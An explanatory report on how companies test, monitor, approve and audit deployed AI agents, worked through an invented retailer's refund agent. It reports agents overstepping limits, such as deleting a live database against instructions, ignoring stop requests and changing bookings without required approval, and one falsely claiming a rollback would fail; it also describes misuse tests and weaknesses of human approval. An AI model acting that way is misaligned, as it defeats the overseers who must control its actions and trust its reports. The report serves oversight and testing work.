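# How companies check the AI agents they deploy: quality assurance staff, internal auditors and certification

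## What an AI agent is and who checks it inside a company

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases, email or payment systems. The model takes in and produces text, and the surrounding software treats some of its output as instructions to other programs, for example to look up an order or send a message. The result goes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a person takes over. A company that uses an agent has to judge whether the agent behaves acceptably in the company's own business. Quality assurance (QA) staff and internal auditors already do comparable work. QA staff check that software or service work meets set requirements, and internal auditors examine a company's risks and controls on behalf of its board. It is still unclear how much of the checking of agents these employees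 do and how well they can do it.

Definitions of an agent vary. An OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collects the features that definitions cite most often. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory and industry texts, criticises legal definitions for confusing a model's capabilities with the architecture around it. The difference matters to anyone checking an agent, because the same model can do little damage if its software only lets it read a returns policy, and a good deal more if the software lets it pay out money.

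### Developers, vendors and deployers

The developer is the firm, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the underlying model. A vendor builds an agent on a developer's model and sells it to other companies. The deployer uses the agent in its own business, after buying it from a vendor or building it in-house. Most companies that use AI rely on something another firm made. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that free-to-use software and purchased external software were the most common ways British industries adopted AI of any kind.

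A developer tests its model before it is connected to a particular retailer's order database, and without knowing that retailer's returns policy. A vendor knows which tools its agent can use, and may also have the records of live conversations if it hosts the agent. Only the deployer can see the model together with its tools, permissions, customer data and the company rules that determine whether an answer is right. Those rules change, so a correct answer can become wrong even if the model stays the same, as when a retailer cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30.

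Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. The framework covers companies that build their own agents and those that use a third party's.

Estimates of how many companies are in this position depend on who answers the survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22 percent. "Scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots, so these figures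 exclude trials. They may still be too high because at least 1,078 of the respondents were executives or senior managers, and surveys of such people tend to give higher figures. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) cites one that put AI use at 71 percent of UK firms, while its own survey found 35 percent among businesses with ten or more employees.

Official statistics elsewhere are lower too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function in the months around the start of 2026. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) comes closest to counting agents. It reports that 19.2 percent of businesses used AI and that 28.2 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all businesses, used virtual agents or chatbots. That category includes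 simple chatbots that perform no actions. The McKinsey figure is best read as describing large companies, where agents are now common, rather than the typical firm.

### A retailer's service agent

The examples and arithmetic throughout use an invented retailer whose service agent handles 20,000 customer conversations a week. The agent answers questions about company policy, such as how long a customer has to return a coat, and proposes 2,000 refunds a week. Typically, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent retrieves the order and the returns policy, then proposes a refund with an amount and a reason. The refund is paid only after a person or another system accepts the proposal. Each percentage point of error means 200 faulty conversations a week or, counting only refunds, 20 faulty proposals.

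The agent can fail in four ways:

1. It can make a wrong policy statement, for instance by promising a customer 60 days for a return when the policy allows 30. The only trace is a sentence in a transcript, at least until the customer turns up on day 45.
2. It can propose a wrong refund, by getting the amount or the customer's entitlement wrong. An overpayment shows in the payment records. A refund that the agent should have proposed and did not leaves no payment to find.
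3. It can leak customer data, as when a reply to one customer contains another customer's address.
4. It can take an action outside its permissions. Suppose the retailer allows it to read orders and propose refunds, and it changes a delivery address as well. The new address may even be correct. The fault is that the agent could make the change at all.

The list is close to the harms in Singapore's framework. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a malfunctioning agent may make mistakes, act without authority, treat people with bias, expose data or disrupt connected systems. The retailer example leaves out bias and disruption for simplicity, although a real retailer would want to know whether its agent refuses some groups of customers more often than others. Mayer Brown also describes the framework's first remedy, which is to give an agent only the tools and data its task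 requires. Such a limit is a control, meaning a rule, step or technical restriction that exists to prevent or detect a particular error. It deals well with the changed delivery address but does nothing about the 60-day promise, because an agent that answers policy questions needs permission to answer them.

### The people who may check it

The employees who work beside the agent see its output first. At the retailer, they are service staff who accept or reject the refunds it proposes and take over conversations it cannot finish. Human approval means that a proposed action takes effect only after a person accepts it.

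Software testers run the agent on prepared tasks before customers meet it. Reviewers of customer conversations read or listen to a sample of completed contacts and score them, a job that call centres created for human staff long before there were AI agents. Both jobs go by the name of quality assurance, though a tester and a conversation reviewer may share neither a manager nor a method. (Call centres also use the word "agent" for a human employee. Here it always means the software.)

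Risk and compliance teams set limits on what the agent may do and check that its use complies with the law and company policy. Internal auditors examine whether all these arrangements work and report to the board. Outside assessors may then examine the agent, the company or the staff against a published standard.

### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the auditors' international professional association. The 2020 version of its Three Lines Model sorts such people by what they do about risk and whom they answer to. The model addresses the distance between a company's owners and its daily business. Owners trust a board to oversee the company, but board members typically meet a few times a year and leave the running of the business to managers. *The Three Lines Model*, an explanatory paper the IIA published the same year, says this puts "two degrees of separation"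 between the owners and events. The board can ask managers how things are going, but the managers are then describing their own work.

First-line roles belong to the people who provide the company's products and services and to the functions that support them. These people manage the risks of their own work and must keep the board informed about planned and actual results and about risk. At the retailer, they are the head of customer service, the team that configures the agent and the staff who approve refunds.

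People in second-line roles give the first line expertise and support in managing risk, and they monitor and challenge how it does so. The 2020 text lists compliance, information security and quality assurance among the areas they may cover. They also report on whether the company's risk management is adequate and effective. Some report directly to the board, and the law often requires this in regulated financial institutions. The IIA holds that even these roles are "never fully independent from management", because they contribute to management's decisions. For example, a compliance officer who sets the agent's refund limit at £100 has made a management decision.

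Internal audit is the third line, and it answers to the board. The board approves the audit plan and its resources, hires and dismisses the head of internal audit, and can meet that person without managers present. Auditors need unrestricted access to people and data. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. Assurance here means a reasoned conclusion, by someone not responsible for the work, that the work meets stated criteria. If the retailer's auditors had helped write the agent's refund rules, the board would have to find a qualified outsider to examine those rules.

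Outside assessors are separate from the three lines. They work to satisfy laws and regulators, or to supplement the internal checks when managers or the board ask. The board is accountable to the company's stakeholders. Although the lines are numbered, all the roles operate at once. The lines need not match departments, and one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties.

A new statement replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure survives. But the place of quality assurance has become less clear. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, notes that the 2013 text listed quality and inspection as second-line functions, the 2020 text mentioned only what such functions might focus on, and the 2026 text gives no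 examples. He complains that the new wording would cover not only an IT quality assurance department but also production supervisors and senior management.

The complaint applies directly to agents. A tester on the team building the retailer's agent, whose manager wants it live by November, does a first-line job whatever their title, while a quality department that reports to a chief risk officer is in the second line. Neither has an auditor's independence, so the phrase "QA and audit" groups together people who differ considerably in how freely they can report bad news.

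The lines also may not share their findings with each other. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Sixty percent of organisations had not started to integrate the work of their assurance functions or were at an early stage, and 9 percent had a mature effort. At the retailer, conversation reviewers could know about a recurring policy error for months without the auditors ever learning of it.

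### Testing, monitoring, audit and certification

An evaluation is any test or measurement of how an agent or model behaves. Much of what companies do to check an agent is evaluation, but an audit may involve very little of it, and a certificate may be based on none. The four activities below differ in what the checker looks at and who relies on the result.

| Activity | What the checker examines | When | At the retailer |
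|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The agent's behaviour on tasks chosen in advance, usually with known right answers | Before release, and again after each change | A tester runs 300 invented refund requests and compares the proposals with the policy |
| Monitoring | The agent's behaviour with real customers, where nobody has written down the right answer beforehand | Continuously, or by regular sample | A reviewer reads some of last week's 20,000 conversations |
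| Audit | Whether the company's controls, its testing and monitoring among them, have a sound design and work in practice | At intervals, according to a plan | An auditor checks whether staff who approve refunds ever reject one, and reports to the board |
| Certification | Whether a person, organisation or product meets a published standard | At a set date, usually with renewals | An outside body issues a certificate that the retailer can show to business partners |

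A test can include situations that have not yet happened, such as a customer trying to trick the agent into revealing an address, but only if somebody thought of them. Monitoring catches unanticipated problems after they have happened to a customer. An auditor can find that reviewers have skipped their weekly sample since March without reading any conversations, but an auditor who hasn't read them can miss an agent that gives bad answers under controls that look orderly on paper. A certificate's value depends on the standard behind it, and one that covers the retailer's management procedures is not evidence that the agent handled any particular refund correctly.

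Human approval is a control within the work process, applied to one case at a time. Companies can use testing, monitoring or audits to check how well it functions.

Some checks involve no person at the moment of decision. A company can automatically run a test set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected results, whenever the agent changes, and a second language model, called a model judge, can do the scoring. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey on changes to code and live systems. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56 percent said they already allowed certain changes based on automated evaluation results alone, or were preparing their systems to allow this within a year. The share in the July survey was 75 percent, and the drop may partly reflect who happened to answer.

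### Who the evaluators are

This report asks whether QA and audit staff evaluate the agents their companies deploy, and whether they are equipped to. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that domain experts, operators and end users do much of the evaluation. Developers also run their own evaluations before a deployer sees the model. There are still good reasons to expect QA and audit staff to do this work, because testers already decide whether software is fit for release, conversation reviewers already score service work, and the board already listens to auditors.

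To be equipped for the job, a checker needs access to the right records, enough knowledge of the business to recognise an error, enough time to look, and a manager who will accept an unwelcome result. The retailer's four failures differ in what they require of a checker. Someone in the returns department would spot the 60-day promise at once if shown the transcript, but an auditor going through the payment records could work for weeks without finding it. In the case of the changed delivery address, the conversation may read perfectly well, and only someone who can compare the system's logs with the agent's permissions would see that anything went wrong.

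## Case-by-case approval by the staff who use the agent

The service staff who approve the agent's refunds are the last people who can stop a wrong refund before it is paid. They see the refunds the agent proposes but few of its other conversations, so they will usually miss a false policy statement or a leaked address.

### The steps of an approval

An approval starts when the agent's software holds back a proposed refund. The software has to enforce this step because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

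Next, a rule or a score determines whether a person has to review the proposed action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which the software blocks actions that match a deny rule, lets through those that match an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. The retailer might block any refund above the price of the order, pay anything under £15 at once and ask a person about the rest. With a confidence score, a second model estimates how likely each proposal is to be right, and only those with low scores go to a person.

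If a tool is sorted into the wrong category, the agent may use it without anyone reviewing the action. Yan had a language model sort agents' tools into categories such as deleting or spending, and then simulated a ban on each category. The bans failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped.

The person then sees some evidence. A request can look harmless on its own and still be wrong because of something that happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. At the retailer, a £38 refund for a broken kettle looks fine unless the screen also shows that a colleague refunded the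 same kettle by phone on Tuesday.

The person accepts, edits or rejects the proposal. Acceptance should apply only to the exact request on the screen, so that any later change to the amount cancels it. Rejection may not stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Similarly, the retailer's agent might offer £60 of store credit after a £60 refund is rejected.

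Finally, the system may or may not record the decision. A useful record includes the original proposal, the evidence shown on the screen, the person's decision and any correction. If the retailer records only the final payment, a £60 proposal that an employee cut to £40 will later look like a correct £40 proposal, which hides the agent's error.

Companies seem to have trouble reconstructing what their agents did, although the evidence comes from a survey commissioned by Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building and governing agents. Salivio (2026), in *Kore.ai survey says firms face unmanaged AI agent risk*, reports that 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 70 percent had experienced a failure that their teams could not trace. The polling firm Propeller Insights questioned more than 400 IT leaders at large US organisations. The 79 percent includes anyone who has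 ever reversed a single action, so it does not measure how often agents make errors. The stated margin of error of 3 percentage points would require a random sample of about 1,070 people.

### What the builders of agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025 and later revised, provides better evidence on who checks agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all gathered between April and November 2025. Its main results concern the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

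Among these systems, 74 percent relied on human checking, 52 percent on a model judge and 42 percent on fixed rules. In 68 percent, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no test set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users.

Among the teams interviewed, one has an agent that recommends fixes for technical incidents, and engineers carry them out. Teams that use a model to judge answers, including one that automates insurance work, send answers with low confidence scores to experts, along with a random sample of high-scoring ones. For agents that deal with outside customers, some teams require human approval at critical steps, an arrangement similar to the retailer's refund queue.

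The 74 percent figure is uncertain because it represents only 23 of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, which was in an optional second part of the survey. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could lie anywhere between about 57 and 86 percent. This sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through an agent conference, an online course and professional networks. The paper's abstract says that 74 percent "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods and were not asked which mattered most. The human evaluation category also combined expert review with crowdsourced ratings and deliberate attempts to break the system.

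The study is evidence, though not decisive, against the claim that QA and audit staff are the main evaluators. Pan and colleagues name the human checkers as domain experts, operators and end users, and do not mention internal auditors. But the questionnaire listed methods, not departments, and a "domain expert" who reviews refunds could well work in the quality department. The respondents were also mostly engineers, who may not know what an audit team does with their agent a year after release. The study gives good reason to think that people close to the work do much of the checking, but it did not measure the share done by independent staff.

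The data also predate a change in how long some agents work alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work stayed near 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) gives later figures for OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's programming agent. On 11 June 2026, the median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

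Nobody can approve every step of that work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges this and recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is. Programming is a special case, though, because software tests catch many errors quickly, and very few people elsewhere resemble the heaviest users at an AI developer. A limit of ten steps may still be normal for service agents.

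### Fifty hours a week

Reviewing the retailer's 2,000 weekly refund proposals at 90 seconds each takes 50 hours. If an employee can spend 30 hours a week on approvals, the job needs nearly two people. The table shows what happens as the agent takes on more work, first if the retailer still spends 90 seconds on each proposal and then if it keeps the total review time at 50 hours a week.

| Proposals a week | Staff hours at 90 seconds each | Seconds for each proposal within 50 hours |
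|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 90 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 45 |
| 6,000 | 150 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 18 |

In 90 seconds an employee can read the customer's message, open the order and compare the amount with the policy, but 18 seconds is enough for little more than reading the agent's summary. A manager who bought the agent to save labour will still find the third column more attractive than the second, and the only visible effect of shorter reviews is that customers get their refunds sooner.

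In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which were unsafe. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
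| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence probably helped too, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was a fall of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the two fuller screens did equally badly, with people approving 7 of 30 on each.

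The third column of that table matters more at the retailer than in the experiment. Suppose 3 percent of the retailer's refund proposals are faulty, so that each week 60 are faulty and 1,940 are sound. If the volunteers' rates carried over, approvers with the short description would pay 33 faulty refunds and turn down 162 sound ones. With the best screen, they would pay 14 or 15 faulty refunds and turn down 275 sound ones. The retailer would stop about 18 more errors but keep about 113 more customers waiting for money they are owed. The rates would certainly shift, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who see an error only once in 33 cases are likely to reject fewer proposals of both kinds. Even so, a retailer that counts only the errors its approvers catch will miss the sound refunds they reject, which may be more numerous.

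An allow rule saves more time than any screen. If the retailer paid small refunds automatically and these made up 70 percent of the proposals, staff would have 600 left to review, or 15 hours of work. If small refunds go wrong as often as large ones, 42 of the 1,400 automatic payments each week would be faulty, and only later sampling could find them.

### Automation bias

Even an approver with enough time may approve things they should reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an approver might accept the agent's proposal of £60 when the policy allows £40, or overlook a missing item in the customer's message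 because the agent's summary mentions only the broken kettle.

For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous command when they approve an agent's requests. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. A refund approver who spends 90 seconds on each proposal finishes the fiftieth after an hour and a quarter.

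The company published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers had little reason to care about code that wasn't theirs. Careful employees might therefore do better than 13.6 percent. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and treats this as a sign of reflexive clicking. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect approver would also accept 97 percent of the retailer's proposals if 3 percent were faulty. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, which is stronger evidence because it shows that they read some of what the agent presents.

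Yan studied people outside the software industry. In a simulated day, 113 participants supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. For another group, a model screened the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but participants still approved 46.1 percent of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88 percent of those deciding case by case approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21 percent approved a public post about the trip.

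Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the agent's actions were approved automatically. The retailer can deny its staff the option of automatic approval, but it can't stop them from clicking "accept" without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may be due less to trust than to fatigue and pressure to deliver. A manager creates that pressure by ranking approvers by the number of refunds they clear in an hour.

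Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to experienced service staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The retailer's approvers are more like the experts, because they know the returns policy and will hear from angry customers.

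Expertise helps only up to a point, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. An agent that gets 97 out of 100 refunds right gives its approvers the same reason every day. Language models seem to have a similar effect on experts. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a current model showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

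### What helps

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. At the retailer, an employee would read the complaint, consult the policy and enter a refund amount before seeing the agent's proposal. This means doing the job twice, so it makes sense for large refunds or a small random share, but doing it for all 2,000 would defeat the purpose of the agent.

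Explanations help less than their popularity suggests. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can make people rely on the machine more, and that they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the order line and the policy clause is therefore more useful than a paragraph from the agent on why the customer deserves £38. The approver can use the link to find an error, while reading the paragraph may only persuade them to accept it.

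The retailer can also make it easier for staff to disagree with the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Many approval forms have one button for "accept" and a compulsory text box for "reject", so rejecting takes more effort than accepting, when it should take less. Letting staff choose from a list of common reasons and edit the amount would make rejecting easier.

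Reducing the number of requests to relieve fatigue can weaken protection, depending on how it is done. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Requests fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably from those of the other groups, so surveying approvers may not reveal whether approval works. A retailer would do better to have the returns department write firm limits, such as no second refund on one order, than to ask each approver for preferences.

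Automated checks did far better than people in Anthropic's test. The company's classifier, a model that screens each action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. People caught only six commands that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent. The commands in the test were plainly destructive. A classifier without the current returns policy could not detect that a £60 refund should have been £40. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

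The retailer can test its own approvers by copying the experiment. It can slip a few wrong proposals into the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the staff reject. Twenty a week would add half an hour of work. After a month the retailer would have 80 results, enough to distinguish approvers who catch most errors from those who catch one in seven. It should also keep the planted cases, and any wrong proposals the staff missed, out of any collection of past approvals it later uses as correct answers. Otherwise every wrongly approved refund would become an example for the agent to match.

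## Testing an agent before release

Case-by-case approval starts only once the agent is live. Software testers can check its policy answers and refunds for mistakes before any customer uses it. Most of their usual method still works, although some of the assumptions behind it don't hold for agents.

### How software testers work

A tester starts from a requirement, which states what the software must do. One of the retailer's requirements might be that customers can return an unworn coat within 30 days of delivery. The tester uses this requirement to write test cases, each with a starting situation, an input and an expected result. In one case, the customer asks to return the coat 29 days after delivery, and the expected result is an accepted return. In another, the customer asks on day 31, and the expected result is a refusal. A case passes if the actual result matches the expected one.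 Whenever someone changes the software, the tester runs a regression test, which repeats the old cases to see whether the change has broken something that used to work.

With ordinary software, running a test case once is usually enough, because a program that accepts the coat on day 29 will keep accepting it until somebody changes the code. An agent may accept it on the first run and refuse it on the second, because language models normally choose each word partly at random, and one different word early in a task can lead to a different action later. A single pass therefore shows that the agent can handle the case, but not that it will do so every time.

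An agent's performance can also depend on how a request is worded. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which compares agents over repeated runs of the same tasks, found that most models handled technical faults well but that some were far more sensitive than others to superficial rewording of their instructions. Testing an agent with "I would like to return a coat" therefore doesn't show how it will respond to "coat's rubbish, want my money back".

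The expected result is also harder to write down for an agent. An agent could refuse a late return in hundreds of acceptable ways, and a program that compares its reply with a single sample answer would fail nearly all of them. Testers therefore struggle to determine what the right result is, and so whether a test has passed. In a technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO (2020) calls this the "test oracle problem" and treats it as the main challenge. The problem is much smaller for actions than for words, since the refund for a £38 kettle should be £38 however the agent words its reply.

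The retailer doesn't control every part of the agent it tests. A vendor can replace the underlying model while the retailer's own settings stay the same, and the earlier test results then apply to a system that is no longer in use.

### What the standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main standards for software quality and testing. The current edition of ISO/IEC 25010, from 2023, lists nine characteristics of quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Testers can use the list to find what their tests have missed, such as what the agent tells customers when the order database is slow to respond.

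ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, adapts this model to AI. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a guide for software architects, it adds six sub-characteristics and changes the definition of functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Because the standard allows for some wrong answers, the company has to decide how many it will tolerate, whereas under an ordinary requirement every wrong refund would be a defect to fix.

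ISO is revising 25059 and lists voting on the draft second edition as closed. CEN's entry for the European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, gives July 2027 as the publication date. ISO is also revising ISO/IEC 25058, a companion document on how to measure the characteristics.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series covers test processes, test documents and techniques for designing test cases. In November 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification on how to apply the series to AI (ISO, 2025). It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong and choose their tests accordingly. The retailer, for example, would write more test cases about leaked addresses than about clumsy greetings. The specification also includes tests of data quality and of the model itself. A deployer will find some of these hard to use because it has usually never seen the developer's training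 data.

Guidance on generative AI is still incomplete. A planned part of the same series, 42119-8, covers the quality of systems that take a text prompt and return text, and ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft. In April 2025, ISO registered a project on red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A part on verification and validation, which includes simulation, reached a final draft in 2026. Judging by its stated scope, 42119-8 could help a tester with the false promise of a 60-day return. It would help less with the changed delivery address, because the fault there is in an action and the text may be fine.

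### An agent test, step by step

The most detailed methods for testing an agent's actions come from research benchmarks. Microsoft's open-source ThinkingBox is a useful model because its tasks resemble office work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes 507 tasks in five fictional organisations, including a retailer, a travel company and an insurer. The basic idea predates ThinkingBox. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, credits a 2024 benchmark called tau-bench with judging service conversations by the final state of the database and by whether the agent could repeat its success.

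The retailer's tester would begin with real tickets from past customers, after removing names and addresses. Someone in the returns department would then write the correct outcome for each. They can't just copy the outcome from the old ticket, because the employee who handled it may have made a mistake or the returns period may have changed since. The set needs ordinary requests, requests close to a limit, and requests the agent should refuse. Software testers seldom have the knowledge this step requires, which is one reason the domain experts in the study by Pan and colleagues do so much of the checking.

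Next, the tester builds a small copy of the retailer's systems with invented orders and customers. The agent can change these records only through test versions of its tools. ThinkingBox creates a fresh copy for each attempt and destroys it afterwards. Otherwise, a refund from the first attempt would still be in the records during the second, and the agent might correctly refuse to refund the same kettle again.

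A second language model plays the customer. It has private notes, such as the order number and the fact that a kettle arrived broken, and gives each detail only when the agent asks, so the test covers whether the agent collects the information it needs. The simulated customer may make mistakes, such as giving an order number that isn't in its notes, so the tester has to read some of the failed conversations before concluding that the agent caused the failure.

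When the conversation ends, the test program compares the records with the expected ones. In Microsoft's main example, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room and the agent replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the transcript would pass the agent. The program does not require a particular order of steps, since an agent that checks the ticket before the booking may do the job just as well. To assess wording, a model judge checks one narrow point, such as whether the reply made clear that the hotel could not guarantee the room.

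A test's expected result must include the conditions for an action as well as the action itself. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a case in which a traveller wants to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which needs a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, made the change without approval, refunded the difference and marked the ticket as solved. The traveller would have been pleased, and a test that checked only the room type would have passed all 15 attempts.

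Some failures leave the database unchanged. If the agent tells one customer another's address, every record is still correct, so the tester must search the replies for personal data that the simulated customer should not receive. The tester should also check the log of tool calls for records the agent opened without needing them.

In Microsoft's tests, an average of 77.5 percent of failed runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. Another 14.6 percent ended with a wrong change or no change to the records. Only 7.9 percent failed mainly because of what the agent told the customer, so a review of tone and politeness would have missed most of the failures.

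The tester then tries misuse. One simulated customer claims to be a shop manager and demands a refund without an order. Another asks where "my sister's parcel" is going, and a third pastes in fake instructions from head office. Ordinary tickets contain few such attempts, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to misuse.

Companies also need to check the tests themselves, because a test can reward an agent for doing nothing. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored higher on tau-bench than one running on o3-mini, an OpenAI model of the time. If 60 of the retailer's 200 cases should end without a refund, and the program checks only the payment records, an agent that does nothing scores 30 percent. Running such an agent through the test takes a few minutes and identifies every case that needs a further check,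 such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason for the refusal.

### Keeping tests away from live systems

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

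Development and testing always involve mistakes, and companies normally confine them to a copy of the system, where they do no harm. In this case the agent could reach the live data while the application was still being built, and the only barrier was a written instruction. The retailer's test agent therefore needs its own passwords that open only the test copy, and a dummy payment service that records refunds without sending money. Somebody should also practise restoring the live database before release, rather than rely on the agent's output about whether it can be restored.

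A test copy is tidier than the live system because it lacks unusual cases, such as a 2019 order with two delivery addresses or a customer who writes in three languages. To include such cases, the retailer can let the agent draft answers to live questions for a week while staff write and send their own. The tester can then compare the two sets of answers. The agent needs only permission to read records during this trial.

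### Repeating each test

Suppose the agent handles a certain kind of broken-kettle request correctly 90 percent of the time, and each run is independent of the others. A tester who runs the case eight times has a 43 percent chance (0.9 to the power 8) of seeing no failures. If eight customers send in that kind of request, at least one of them will probably get the wrong answer.

Strong evidence of reliability takes many runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails a case less than 1 percent of the time, the tester needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. Few companies would do this for 200 cases. A sensible compromise is to run most cases five or ten times and reserve the 299 runs for the few where an error is expensive.

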